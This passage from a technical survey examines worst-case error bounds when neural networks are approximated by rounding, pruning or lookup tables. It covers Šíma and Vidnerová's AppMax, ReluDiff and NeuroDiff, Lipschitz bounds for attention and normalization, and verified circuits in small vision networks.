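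The product of norms also limits the size of the outputs to B‖W₁‖…‖Wₙ‖. With ten layers of norm 2 and a relative change of 0.1% in each, the error bound is about 2.7% of that limit. The outputs of trained networks usually stay well below the limit, so the bound can be large compared with them. In the ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues examined, the product of norms was about 40 times the steepest slope they found. If that network has no steeper slope and no biases, no output exceeds 2.5% of the limit, so an error bound of 2.7% is vacuous.

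### Interval propagation through the digit classifier

Šíma and Vidnerová computed a worst-case error bound for an MNIST digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 2,000 and 1,000 ReLU neurons, and ten outputs. They rounded its roughly 3.6 million weights from 32 bits to 16. Shorter weights save energy. Šíma and Vidnerová cite an estimate that an 8-bit multiplication uses 18.5 times less energy than a 32-bit floating-point one. The bound covers every image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the error is the sum of the absolute differences in the ten logits.

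Their method, interval propagation, follows individual neurons instead of whole layers. For each neuron it keeps two intervals, one for the values the neuron can take and one for its error. Consider a neuron with two inputs:

| | Largest value | Error so far | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Input 2 | 3 | −0.02 to 0.01 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

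The weight changes, −0.02 and −0.01, can lower the neuron's total by up to 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.07. The errors already present can lower it by a further 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.008, or raise it by 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.016. The new error interval therefore runs from −0.078 to 0.016. ReLU can shrink an error to zero but can't enlarge it, so the method only has to make sure the interval contains zero before moving to the next layer.

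This is the recursion again, with the sum of the magnitudes of a neuron's weights in place of the operator norm. In the digit classifier, the error intervals grow quickly:

| Layer | Narrowest error interval | Widest error interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0016 to 0.0028 | −0.0142 to 0.0157 |
| 2 | −2.07 to 2.06 | −2.63 to 2.66 |
| 3 | −57.6 to 58.6 | −84.9 to 85.2 |

The first layer's intervals are exact before the ReLU, because the pixels vary independently and some black-and-white image reaches each endpoint. The widest interval grows by a factor of about 170 in the second layer and 32 in the third.

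The bound on the total error is the sum of the largest possible errors of the ten outputs. Šíma and Vidnerová report only the narrowest and widest of the ten output intervals, so the bound must lie between 10 × 58.6 = 586 and 10 × 85.2 = 852. On all 70,000 MNIST images, the largest total error was 0.033 and the average was 0.008. The bound is therefore about 18,000 to 26,000 times the largest total error on these images.

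Such a bound is almost certainly useless for certifying predictions. With an error of up to 85 in one logit, the 2ε rule requires a margin above 170. The paper doesn't report margins, but typical ones are probably far below 170, because rounding the same network to 4 bits reduced accuracy from 98.30% to 24.85% with an average total error of 81, or about 8 per output. Rounding to 16 bits did not change accuracy.

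### AppMax and the linear regions around images

The worst-case error could lie anywhere between 0.033 and the bound, so Šíma and Vidnerová developed a method called AppMax to search for larger errors. It starts with a difference network, which runs the original and the surrogate on the same input. For each of the ten outputs, one extra ReLU neuron receives the original's logit minus the surrogate's, and another receives the surrogate's minus the original's. One of the two returns the absolute difference and the other returns zero. The total error is the sum of the values returned by all twenty neurons.

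A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. AppMax feeds an image to the difference network and records which neurons are active. It then computes how strongly each pixel affects each neuron by adding up the products of weights along all paths through active neurons. Šíma and Vidnerová call these sums shortcut weights. Each neuron's total must also stay on the same side of zero, which gives one inequality per neuron. Together with the limits on pixel values, these inequalities define a region around the image in which the error is a linear function of the pixels. Solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem with efficient solvers, gives the exact maximum error in that region.

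In the small network R(x − R(2x − 1)) from the beginning, the inner neuron is inactive up to x = ½, so a linear program for the region around the test input 0.2 finds the maximum error of 0.5.

For the digit classifier, AppMax solved one linear program for each of the 70,000 images and found a largest error of 0.099, three times the largest error on the images. The largest errors in each region averaged 0.031, four times the average error on the images. The worst inputs look like the original digits with visible noise added.

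AppMax gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, not a certified upper bound. The paper's claim of better error guarantees holds for each region AppMax searched, but the difference network has more than 6,000 ReLU neurons, and the images cover at most 70,000 of its activation patterns. An input with a much larger error could lie in any region that contains no MNIST image. Over the whole domain, the worst-case error is known only to be at least 0.099 and at most the interval bound of roughly 590 to 850, which is 5,900 to 8,600 times as large.

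Finding the exact maximum error is NP-hard even with two layers, so no efficient algorithm is likely to close this gap for every network. Šíma and Vidnerová first prove that finding a network's largest output is NP-hard, by constructing networks whose largest output shows whether a hard logic puzzle has a solution. They then round all the weights of the output neuron to zero, which gives a surrogate that always returns zero, so its error equals the original network's output. An efficient way to find the largest error would therefore also find the largest output. This result is about the hardest networks, and the largest error of a particular trained network may be easier to find.

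Šíma and Vidnerová repeated the search with shorter weights and with a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. They used 10,000 test images for the dense classifier and 2,000 for the convolutional one.

| Bits | Dense: accuracy | Dense: largest error on images | Dense: AppMax | Convolutional: accuracy | Convolutional: largest error on images | Convolutional: AppMax |
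|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.30% | 0.025 | 0.093 | 99.25% | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| 12 | 98.30% | 0.61 | 1.05 | 99.25% | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| 8 | 98.30% | 8.2 | 17.6 | 99.25% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 98.30% | 40 | 86 | 99.25% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 24.85% | 301 | 479 | 99.14% | 16.4 | 17.8 |

The largest error in the dense classifier grew more than a thousandfold as weight precision fell from 16 bits to 6, while accuracy stayed the same. The convolutional network has more layers but smaller errors at every bit width, which again suggests that depth alone doesn't determine the error.

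For the dense classifier at 16 bits, searching all 70,000 images instead of the sample raised the largest error on the images by a third, from 0.025 to 0.033, but raised the AppMax figure only from 0.093 to 0.099. AppMax therefore needs fewer images to reach a stable estimate, which is useful because each linear program took about 8 seconds for the dense network and 250 seconds for the convolutional one.

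In the convolutional network, AppMax found errors only about 10% larger than those on the images. The true maximum may still be much larger. This network has far more neurons, which divide the input space into smaller regions, so each search covers less of it. Šíma and Vidnerová suggest also searching the neighbouring regions.

### Disagreements over the predicted digit

A variant of AppMax searches each region for an input that the original network puts in the same class as the image but the rounded network puts in a different one. Šíma and Vidnerová ran it on 5,000 images. In their results, the column for the percentage of regions with such an input lists 0.91 for 16, 12 and 8 bits, 0.88 for 6 bits and 0.89 for 4 bits.

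These numbers must be fractions, not percentages. One image in 5,000 is 0.02%, so 0.91% would not be a whole number of images. The 4-bit figure is stronger evidence. At 4 bits, the rounded network misclassifies about three quarters of the test images, nearly all of which the original classifies correctly. The two networks disagree on each of those images, so the true share can't be below 1%. About nine regions in ten contain a disagreement.

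At 16 bits, the disagreements are minor. On the inputs that AppMax found, both the original and the rounded network gave the two competing classes an average probability of 0.28 each. These were near-ties, which even a tiny error can reverse, so the 91% mainly shows that most regions reach a decision boundary. With fewer bits, the share hardly changes but the disagreements become serious. At 4 bits, the original network gave the class it chose an average probability of 0.57 and the rounded network's choice 0.16, while the rounded network gave them 0.08 and 0.44.

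In a follow-up, *Cross-Entropy Loss of Approximated Deep Neural Networks*, Šíma and Vidnerová excluded near-ties by searching only inputs that the original network classified with at least a chosen probability. They rounded the weights of a smaller classifier, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, to 4 binary digits. The rounded network misclassified one of 1,135 images of the digit 1. With a required probability of 0.3, the search found misclassified inputs in 134 regions. The number of regions fell to 11 at 0.6 and to zero at 0.8 and above.

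The zero is encouraging but doesn't prove that the networks agree on all confident inputs, even in the regions searched. Cross-entropy measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another, and it involves exponentials, which a linear program can't handle. The method replaces them with straight-line pieces that lie on or above the curve, then finds the input with the highest upper bound on the cross-entropy. The count covers only whether the rounded network misclassifies that input, and the network could still misclassify another input in the region that has a lower bound.

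### Why the bound is so loose

Both the recursion and interval propagation add up worst cases that may require different inputs to the network, the same problem as with the separate minima in the max-of-four proofs. In the digit classifier, the interval for a second-layer neuron allows all 2,000 of its inputs to have their most harmful values and errors at once, though no image is likely to produce that combination.

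Errors can also cancel, as in this example. A network with one input x between 0 and 1 has 1,000 pairs of neurons, and every neuron computes 1.02x. The output adds one neuron from each pair and subtracts the other, so it is always zero. Rounding 1.02 to 1 leaves it at zero. Three ways of bounding the error give very different answers:

- Interval propagation gives each neuron an error between −0.02 and 0, and the output an error between −20 and 20. It has lost the information that the two neurons in a pair always have the same error.
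- The norm recursion gives 40. The 2,000 errors form a vector of length 0.02 × √2,000, and the output weights have norm √2,000. The recursion ignores the direction of the error vector, which the output weights send to zero.
- Multiplying the output weights by the matrix of weight changes before taking the norm gives the exact answer, zero.

The norm recursion thus has the same weakness as the factor-by-factor bounds in the max-of-four transformer. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) similarly objects to random noise of equal size in all weights, arguing that some directions and patterns of weights affect the margin far more than others and that equal noise cannot reflect this.

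By a rough calculation, cancellation could explain most of the gap in the digit classifier. If a neuron adds n terms of equal size with random signs, the total is typically about √n times one term. Interval propagation allows a total closer to n times one term, which is too high by a factor of about √n. The neurons in the three layers have 784, 2,000 and 1,000 inputs, and the square roots of these numbers multiply to about 40,000. The bound is 18,000 to 26,000 times the errors on the images, which is the same order of magnitude. The worst-case error could still be large, because an unusual image could give many of the terms the same sign.

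### Tighter bounds and their limits

When nothing nonlinear lies between the matrices, the norm of their product can replace the product of their norms for every input. In a ReLU network, the product depends on which neurons are active. AppMax's shortcut weights are such products, and they are exact only within one region. A bound for the whole domain has to cover every activation pattern that can occur.

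Another approach measures how trained networks respond to noise on real data. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) defines a "layer cushion", which compares how strongly a layer responds to its actual inputs with the response its norm would allow. When the cushion is large, random noise shrinks relative to the signal as both pass through the layer. The paper reports that training greatly increased the cushion in VGG-19, a deep image classifier, especially from the eighth layer on, where most of the parameters are. This helps explain why rounding does so little harm on ordinary images. But the measurements come from training images, so they can't replace the norms in a bound that must hold for every possible input.

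Methods that track correlations remain sound for every input in the stated domain. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. Like the recursion, it splits this difference into the old error times the new weight and the old value times the weight change. Where possible, it also writes values and errors as formulas in the inputs instead of ranges. In the example with 1,000 pairs, every neuron's error becomes −0.02x, and the errors cancel exactly.

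When an input domain allows a neuron to be either active or inactive, a single formula no longer describes its output, and ReluDiff has to fall back on a range. Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, reduce the resulting loss in two ways. They bound the difference between two ReLU outputs by sloping planes instead of constants, which preserves part of its dependence on the inputs. They also give the differences of selected neurons names of their own, so that a difference can partly cancel when later layers both add and subtract it. For a tiny network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and weights rounded to whole numbers, the bounds improved at each step:

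| Method | Bound on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds on the two networks | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| Differences followed layer by layer (ReluDiff) | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| With sloping planes | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| With named differences as well | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Tracking the differences between the two networks makes the error bounds only partly tighter. Šíma and Vidnerová's intervals already track these differences and still reach ±85. Simply giving a difference network to a general-purpose verifier doesn't help much either. Paulsen and colleagues tried this with two identical networks, and neither of two verifiers could prove that the outputs agree. One ran out of time after several hours, and the other isn't designed to keep refining its answer.

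The main trade-off for the precision of these methods is that they cover smaller input domains. Paulsen and colleagues rounded three MNIST classifiers from 32 bits to 16 and tried to prove that the score for the target digit changed by less than 1. Each proof covered a box around one test image, in which every pixel could vary by up to 3 of 255 grey levels. ReluDiff proved this for all 100 images on the two smaller networks, but for only 22 on the largest, which had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. The general-purpose verifiers proved none of the cases for the two larger networks. Even a complete set of such proofs would cover only a tiny part of the domain that Šíma and Vidnerová consider.

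Splitting the domain into smaller pieces makes the formulas more accurate, because more neurons stay active or inactive throughout each piece. This works well when there are few inputs. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, ReluDiff needed about 66,000 pieces for one property, while an older verifier needed more than 66 million. With 784 pixels, halving every pixel's range once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Paulsen and colleagues designed the method for control systems with few inputs and acknowledge that splitting may not work as well elsewhere.

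ReluDiff and NeuroDiff also need two networks with the same layout, so that each neuron has a counterpart. Rounding and pruning satisfy this condition, since a pruned neuron can stay in place with weights of zero, but a surrogate with a different architecture doesn't. Both methods assume that only the weights change. Low-precision hardware often rounds the activations too, which adds error in every layer. *QEBVerif* (2022) extends the layer-by-layer approach to networks with rounded weights and activations.

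A bound can also depend on the input, as it does for a bilinear layer. Over the whole pixel domain, the longest input to the first layer is an all-white image, with a length of 28, while a typical handwritten digit is mostly black and much shorter. *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020) therefore looks for the smallest coefficients c₀ to c₃, none of them negative, for which

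‖f(x) − g(x′)‖² ≤ c₀ + c₁‖x‖² + c₂‖x′‖² + c₃‖x − x′‖²

holds for all x and x′ in the domain. Here f is the original network and g the rounded or pruned one. The two inputs may differ because a rounded network often rounds its input as well. A bound of this form can be much smaller for a faint digit than for an all-white image, though it still has to hold for both.

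## How errors pass through attention, normalization and residual connections

In the digit classifier, each layer replaces its input, so a layer with small weights can shrink an error. A transformer block instead computes a change F(x) and adds it to its input, returning x + F(x). The path that carries x around F is a residual connection, and the running total that passes from block to block is the residual stream.

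### The residual growth factor

Suppose an earlier error has moved a block's input from x to x̃. If F has Lipschitz constant L, its output moves by at most L‖x̃ − x‖. The residual connection adds the original error, unchanged, so the error after the block is at most (1 + L)‖x̃ − x‖. If a surrogate within ε of F takes F's place, the worst-case errors before and after the block satisfy

Δ_after ≤ (1 + L)Δ_before + ε.

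Here ε has to hold for every input the surrogate network can produce at this point, including some that may never occur in the original network.

Over N blocks, an error in the first input grows by a factor of at most (1 + L)ᴺ:

| L | 12 blocks | 32 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 431,000 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 10 | 3.1 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10³³ |

If every block also adds its own error ε, the total can reach ε((1 + L)ᴺ − 1)/L. For 12 blocks with L = 0.05, this is 15.9ε, not much more than the 12ε from simply adding the errors. With L = 1 it is 4,095ε.

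A standard transformer block has two residual steps, one for attention and one for the MLP, so the exponent is twice the number of blocks. Twelve blocks with L = 1 in both steps give a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Keeping L at or below 1/N in each of N steps keeps the factor below e ≈ 2.72 at any depth.

The factor 1 + L is exact for F(x) = Lx, but it ignores the direction in which F moves an error. If F(x) = −x/2, the block returns x/2 and halves every error, although L = ½ and the formula allows growth by a factor of 1.5. The formula never gives a factor below 1, however small the weights are. When L is below 1, F can cancel at most a fraction L of an error, so at least a fraction 1 − L remains.

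### Attention on unbounded inputs

For attention, L can be infinite. A head averages the tokens using softmax weights and multiplies the result by a value matrix V, as in the max-of-four transformer. In a simple case, the head has no trained matrices and its tokens are single numbers, so the score for two tokens is their product.

When the tokens are 0, s and −s, the first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a weight of ⅓ and its output is 0. If the first token changes to a small positive number t, its scores for the other two become ts and −ts, and its attention shifts towards s. At t = 0, the output rises at a rate of 2s²/3 + ⅓, where 2s²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. With s = 100, changing the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its output from 0 to 57.5. The rate grows without limit as s increases, so no finite constant bounds it for all inputs.

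Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard multi-head attention with any nonzero weight matrices has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, even with biases added to the queries and keys. They proposed computing scores from the squared distance between tokens instead of the dot product, with the same matrix for queries and keys. This version has a finite constant over all inputs, which grows no faster than √n log n for n tokens. New models can use it, but it gives no bound for a model already trained with dot products.

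### Attention on bounded inputs

Dot-product attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if every token has length at most R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for one head and n tokens this constant is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

A is the product of the key and query matrices divided by √k, where k is the width of the head. GPT-style models use masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For masked attention, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. The length of a sequence is the square root of the sum of its squared token lengths.

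The proof separates three effects of a small change in the tokens. The change alters the vectors that the head averages. It also alters the attention scores in two ways, by changing the tokens that receive attention and by changing the token that attends. Both effects on the scores depend on how spread out the attended tokens are, as in the three-token example. If the tokens lie in a ball of radius R, their variance is at most R², which gives the factor ‖A‖R².

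The growth with √n arises because one token can affect all n outputs. Suppose V is the identity and all n tokens attend almost entirely to one of them. Moving that token by 1 then moves each output by about 1, which changes the whole output sequence by about √n.

Castin and colleagues describe their bound as tight in n, meaning only that it grows with n at the right rate. For masked attention with A and V both the identity, R = 10 and 101 tokens, the bound is about 1,750, while their general lower bound is only 10. The configuration from Kim and colleagues' proof gives a higher lower bound. With the last token at zero and 50 others at each end of a diameter of the ball, the variance is 99, so the true constant is at least 99. The bound could therefore be up to 18 times the true constant.

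The values in this example are not extreme. It has ‖A‖R² = 100, and Castin and colleagues' measurements imply that ‖A‖R² is at least of the order of 100 to 1,000 in pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. With L = 1,750, the residual formula gives a growth factor of about 8 × 10³⁸ over 12 attention steps, before counting the MLPs. Another bound doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with ‖A‖R² and would give about 2 × 10⁸⁹ for a single head in this example.

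### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured how sensitive attention is on real text using its local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it magnifies a tiny change to a given input. They took sequences of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles, ran them through each model, and recorded the vectors that entered selected attention layers.

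In pretrained BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly as n^¼. From 2 tokens to 100, n^¼ grows by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 7.1 for √n. In pretrained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the typical token length in that model changes with sequence length, so R changes too. Castin and colleagues trace this to GPT-2's learned position vectors.

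They also built inputs meant to make the constant large. Searching by gradient ascent gave poor results, so they used the structure from their lower bound, with one token at length R along an eigenvector of A and all the others at a shared point on the same line. On these inputs the constant did grow as √n. For the two BERT models, the tokens were about as long as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, real tokens had a length of 27.7, but they had to use R = 100 because shorter tokens gave slower growth.

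These inputs went directly into the attention layer, and possibly no text produces them. They are valid evidence about a domain of all vectors up to length R. For a domain of actual token sequences, they show only that a proof that uses only R can't avoid the √n.

### Normalization limits the inputs

Transformers usually supply the radius R themselves, through normalization layers. RMSNorm divides a vector x with d entries by its root-mean-square size:

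N(x) = x/√(‖x‖²/d + τ).

RMSNorm then multiplies each entry by a trained gain. The small constant τ, often 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ and usually written ε, prevents division by zero. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries, so ‖x‖²/d becomes their variance, and adds a trained offset at the end.

Since τ is positive, the denominator is larger than ‖x‖/√d, so the length of N(x) is less than √d for every x. If G is the magnitude of the largest gain, the output of RMSNorm has length at most G√d. For LayerNorm, the bound is G√d plus the length of the offset vector. With d = 768 and all gains equal to 1, G√d is 27.7. This matches the token length that Castin and colleagues found in their untrained GPT-2, whose gains start at 1 and offsets at 0.

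In the original transformer, normalization follows each residual addition. Most newer models normalize only the input to F, so a block computes x + F(N(x)). Attention receives bounded inputs in both designs, so a bound such as Castin and colleagues' applies even if the residual stream's norm becomes very large. The error ε of a surrogate for an attention layer or MLP also needs to be proved only on a bounded domain. Exact normalization guarantees these bounded inputs, but the guarantee can be lost if a polynomial replaces the inverse square root.

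Bounded inputs also limit the total error. If the length of F(N(x)) never exceeds M, this term can differ by at most 2M between two runs of the block. An incoming error Δ therefore grows by at most the smaller of LΔ and 2M. The error can grow exponentially with depth while it is small, but at most linearly after that.

A final normalization before the logits sets an even simpler limit on the error. With width 768 and gains of at most 1, any two RMSNorm outputs are at most 55.4 apart, regardless of the earlier layers, so a larger error bound at this point is vacuous. With a growth factor of 8 × 10³⁸, the initial error must be below about 7 × 10⁻³⁸ for the bound to be useful, even if the final normalization does not amplify the error.

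### Normalization can magnify errors

RMSNorm can amplify errors when its denominator, s = √(‖x‖²/d + τ), is small. A small change perpendicular to x leaves s almost unchanged, so normalization multiplies the change by 1/s. A small change along x also changes s, which cancels most of the effect and leaves a factor of τ/s³. This factor is never larger than 1/s, because s² is at least τ. The local Lipschitz constant before the gains are applied is therefore 1/s.

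With τ = 10⁻⁵, normalization shrinks errors to a tenth for a vector with a root-mean-square size of 10. It leaves them the same at size 1, and multiplies them by 95 at size 0.01 and by 1/√τ, or 316, at size 0. With gains, the Lipschitz constant over all inputs is G/√τ, so there would be no finite constant without τ. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the official code for LipsFormer, an earlier transformer designed to be Lipschitz, sets τ to zero in one normalization step, which may make a bound impossible.

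LayerNorm can greatly amplify errors when the entries of its input vector have low variance, even if the vector has a large norm. With τ = 10⁻⁵, it maps (1000, 1000) to (0, 0) but maps (1000, 1000.001) to about (−0.16, 0.16). Changing one input entry by 0.001 therefore moves the output a distance of about 0.22.

A proof can use a smaller factor if it shows that the inputs stay away from this region. For RMSNorm, if every input has a root-mean-square size of at least ρ, the factor is at most G/√(ρ² + τ). This minimum size is easy to check at the first layer of a language model, because the vocabulary is finite and one can calculate the size of every embedding at every position. Deeper in the network, each vector depends on the whole sequence, and there are too many sequences of ordinary length to check them all.

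In the residual recursion, normalization therefore limits the domain on which a surrogate has to be accurate, but it can also multiply the L of the next part by as much as 316, even with gains of 1.

### Measured errors with lookup tables

Errors measured on real inputs grow far more slowly. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a cryptographic system that lets clients check whether a provider has run the model it advertises. Softmax, normalization and the activation functions don't fit easily into cryptographic proofs, so Wang replaces them with lookup tables that store 1,024 or 2,048 points and interpolate linearly between them.

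In a 12-layer transformer of width 256, the root-mean-square error was 5 × 10⁻⁵ with one layer approximated and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 2.8 times as large, with all twelve approximated. Twelve equal errors would have added up to 12 times a single error if they all pointed in the same direction, and to about √12 (3.5) times if their directions were unrelated.

A residual connection on its own passes an error on unchanged, which counts against Wang's conclusion that residual connections absorb the errors. The errors more likely grow slowly because they point in different directions and partly cancel, and because the blocks respond only weakly to them. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

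Wang also estimates the error in GPT-2-small with the residual recursion, using a measured growth factor of 1.05 per block, which corresponds to L = 0.05. If each layer adds at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the final error should be at most 3.5 × 10⁻³. This calculation is useful as a forecast, but it is not a sound bound, for two reasons:

- The factor of 1.05 is a measurement from a trained model, not a maximum over the whole domain.
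- The allowance for inputs outside a table's range reflects how often they occur, not how much damage they do. The GELU table covers inputs from −6 to 6. If it returned its last value for anything larger, an input of 10 would produce an error of about 4.

The measured errors are also inconclusive. Over 1,000 text sequences, the median of the largest error in any entry was below 4 × 10⁻³, a value slightly above the forecast limit, and half of the sequences had errors at or above the median. The effect on the model's predictions was still negligible. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, changed by less than one part in 10,000.

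### Why slow growth is compatible with a huge bound

Typical error growth can be far below the worst case, as an example with 12 blocks of width 768 shows. In each block, F multiplies the part of its input along one direction by 10 and maps the rest to zero, so L is 10 and an error along that direction grows 11-fold.

An error in a random direction has about 1/768 of its squared length along the special direction. On average, its squared length grows by a factor of (767 + 121)/768 = 1.156, so its length grows by about 7.5%. If each block has its own random special direction, the error typically grows 2.4-fold over all 12 blocks. If all blocks share one special direction, an error along it grows by a factor of 11¹², or 3.1 × 10¹². The residual formula gives the larger factor in both cases because, like the products of norms in the max-of-four transformer, it does not depend on direction.

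A test on text could miss the difference. There is no particular reason for small table errors to point in the sensitive direction, and ordinary text may never produce the token configurations on which attention reacts most strongly. Ordinary text may also keep the residual stream well away from the region where normalization magnifies errors. Measurements like Wang's are therefore good evidence about similar text, but weak evidence about a surrogate whose errors always point the same way, as those of a truncated matrix can.

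### Transformers trained with a limited Lipschitz constant

One way to avoid huge bounds is to limit the size of the weights during training. Newhouse and colleagues did this for transformers with up to 145 million parameters. They also removed layer normalization, modified the attention, and changed how the residual connections combine their two terms. For instance, a block that returns the weighted average (1 − a)x + aF(x), with a between 0 and 1, never enlarges an error if F's Lipschitz constant L is at most 1, whereas x + F(x) can double it.

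Newhouse and colleagues compared two optimizers, the rules that update the weights, and found that the choice matters. AdamW is the usual optimizer, while Muon limits the operator norm of every update. With Muon, ordinary weight decay strictly limits each matrix's norm. If a step first multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and then adds an update of norm at most η, a matrix that starts with norm at most 1/λ can never exceed that limit, because (1/λ)(1 − λη) + η = 1/λ. AdamW gives no such guarantee. The researchers also developed a method that shrinks only the singular values that are too large, instead of all of them.

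| Model and task | Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters, Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | below 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| Ordinary baseline, internet text | none | 39.4% |

A bound below 10 would be useful for a surrogate, because an error of 0.001 in the embedded input could then change the output by at most 0.01, with both measured as root mean squares. But the model with this guarantee lost almost half of the baseline's accuracy, and the bound for the model that matched the baseline is finite but too large to be useful.

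The bound of 10²⁶⁴ probably reflects the method of calculation more than the network. Newhouse and colleagues obtained it by adding and multiplying the components' constants, and they mention that tighter methods exist. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. They take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case, which is reasonable for that batch.

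A Lipschitz constant this large can still be good enough for other purposes. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of examples a transformer can memorize from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. An error bound is proportional to the Lipschitz constant, but this limit depends on the constant's natural logarithm, which is about 608 for a constant of 10²⁶⁴.

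How much accuracy is lost also depends on the architecture. For a plain MLP that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, Newhouse and colleagues reduced the bound from 7,619 to 15.2 while accuracy stayed at about 45%, and the constrained network withstood adversarial changes better. However, 45% is low for this dataset, so the comparison doesn't show whether a strong image classifier could meet the same limit.

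## Pruned subnetworks checked over whole input regions

Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a pruned subnetwork that performs nearly all of a network's computation for one task, such as recognizing a handwritten 5. Its worst-case error as a surrogate for the full network depends on which parts are removed and what replaces them.

### What removing a neuron can change

The simplest replacement for a pruned neuron's output is zero. Critics call this arbitrary because the neuron may never have output zero during training, so later layers may receive inputs unlike any they were trained on. The usual alternatives are the neuron's average activation over a dataset and its activation on a different input.

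Let a(x) be the neuron's activation and w the vector of weights by which the next layer multiplies it. Replacing a(x) with a constant c changes the next layer's totals by (a(x) − c)w. If c is zero, the length of this change is at most the neuron's largest activation times ‖w‖. For a single neuron this bound is exact, because some input in the domain produces the largest activation. If the activation ranges from 0 to 3 and w = (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, the bound is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

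The average activation minimizes the mean squared error but not the worst-case error. If this neuron is rarely active and its average is 0.2, the bound is 2.8 × 0.5 = 1.4. The best constant for the worst case is the midpoint of the range, 1.5, which gives a bound of 0.75. If the replacement is an activation from another input, the bound returns to 1.5, because the two activations can differ by as much as 3.

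For several removed neurons, adding the separate bounds gives a sound bound on the next layer's totals. It can be far too large, as a small network shows that Hadad and colleagues use in one of their proofs. It computes

f(x) = R(x) − R(x) + x,

where R is ReLU and each of the three terms is a separate hidden unit. For x between −1 and 1, removing either ReLU neuron alone changes the output by up to 1. The summed bound for removing both is therefore 2, but the true error is zero, because the two neurons cancel on every input. If the second neuron computed R(0.9x) instead, the summed bound would be 1.9 and the true error 0.1.

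A common search method fails on the same network. The method removes one component at a time and puts it back if the error becomes too large. Removing any one of the three units causes an error of up to 1, so a search with a tolerance below 1 keeps all three, although the third alone would be enough.

### How a verifier checks a circuit

Hadad and colleagues give the whole comparison to a neural-network verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a region of inputs, so they don't have to add up separate bounds. As in AppMax, they build a difference network, here from the original network and a copy with everything outside the circuit set to zero. The verifier checks whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. If it proves that none does, the circuit has a sound error bound of δ over that region.

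Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. Linear relaxation encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines. When a ReLU's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least sx, for any slope s from 0 to 1. In a deeper network, the verifier propagates these linear bounds backwards from the output to the input, which leaves one linear function of the input whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

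Suppose the verifier has to show that R(x) − R(x) never exceeds 0.1 for x between −1 and 1, and treats the two neurons as unrelated. The relaxation gives an upper bound of (x + 1)/2 − sx. With slope s = 0, this reaches 1, no better than subtracting ranges. With s = ½, it equals ½ for every x. The "α" part of the method searches for good slopes. Since ½ is still too high, the verifier splits the range into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. Both neurons return x on the right half and 0 on the left half, so the difference is zero in each case, which completes the proof. The "β" part handles these splits. Each further neuron that can be either active or inactive may double the number of cases, so the time can grow exponentially.

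### Verified circuits in four vision networks

Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in four small networks. Three are image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and the fourth, TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position from runway images. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters. Its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34, though the paper gives the total as 31 in one place.

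Each search used three images, all from one class in the classification tasks, and removed components one at a time. The usual method checked the tolerance only on those three images. The verified method required a proof that the tolerance held throughout a box around each image, in which every pixel could change by up to a stated radius. The researchers then ran the verifier on the circuits from both methods. The table gives averages over at least 100 searches per network.

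| Network | Components | Radius | Tolerance | Usual method: size | Usual method: pass the check | Verified: size | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

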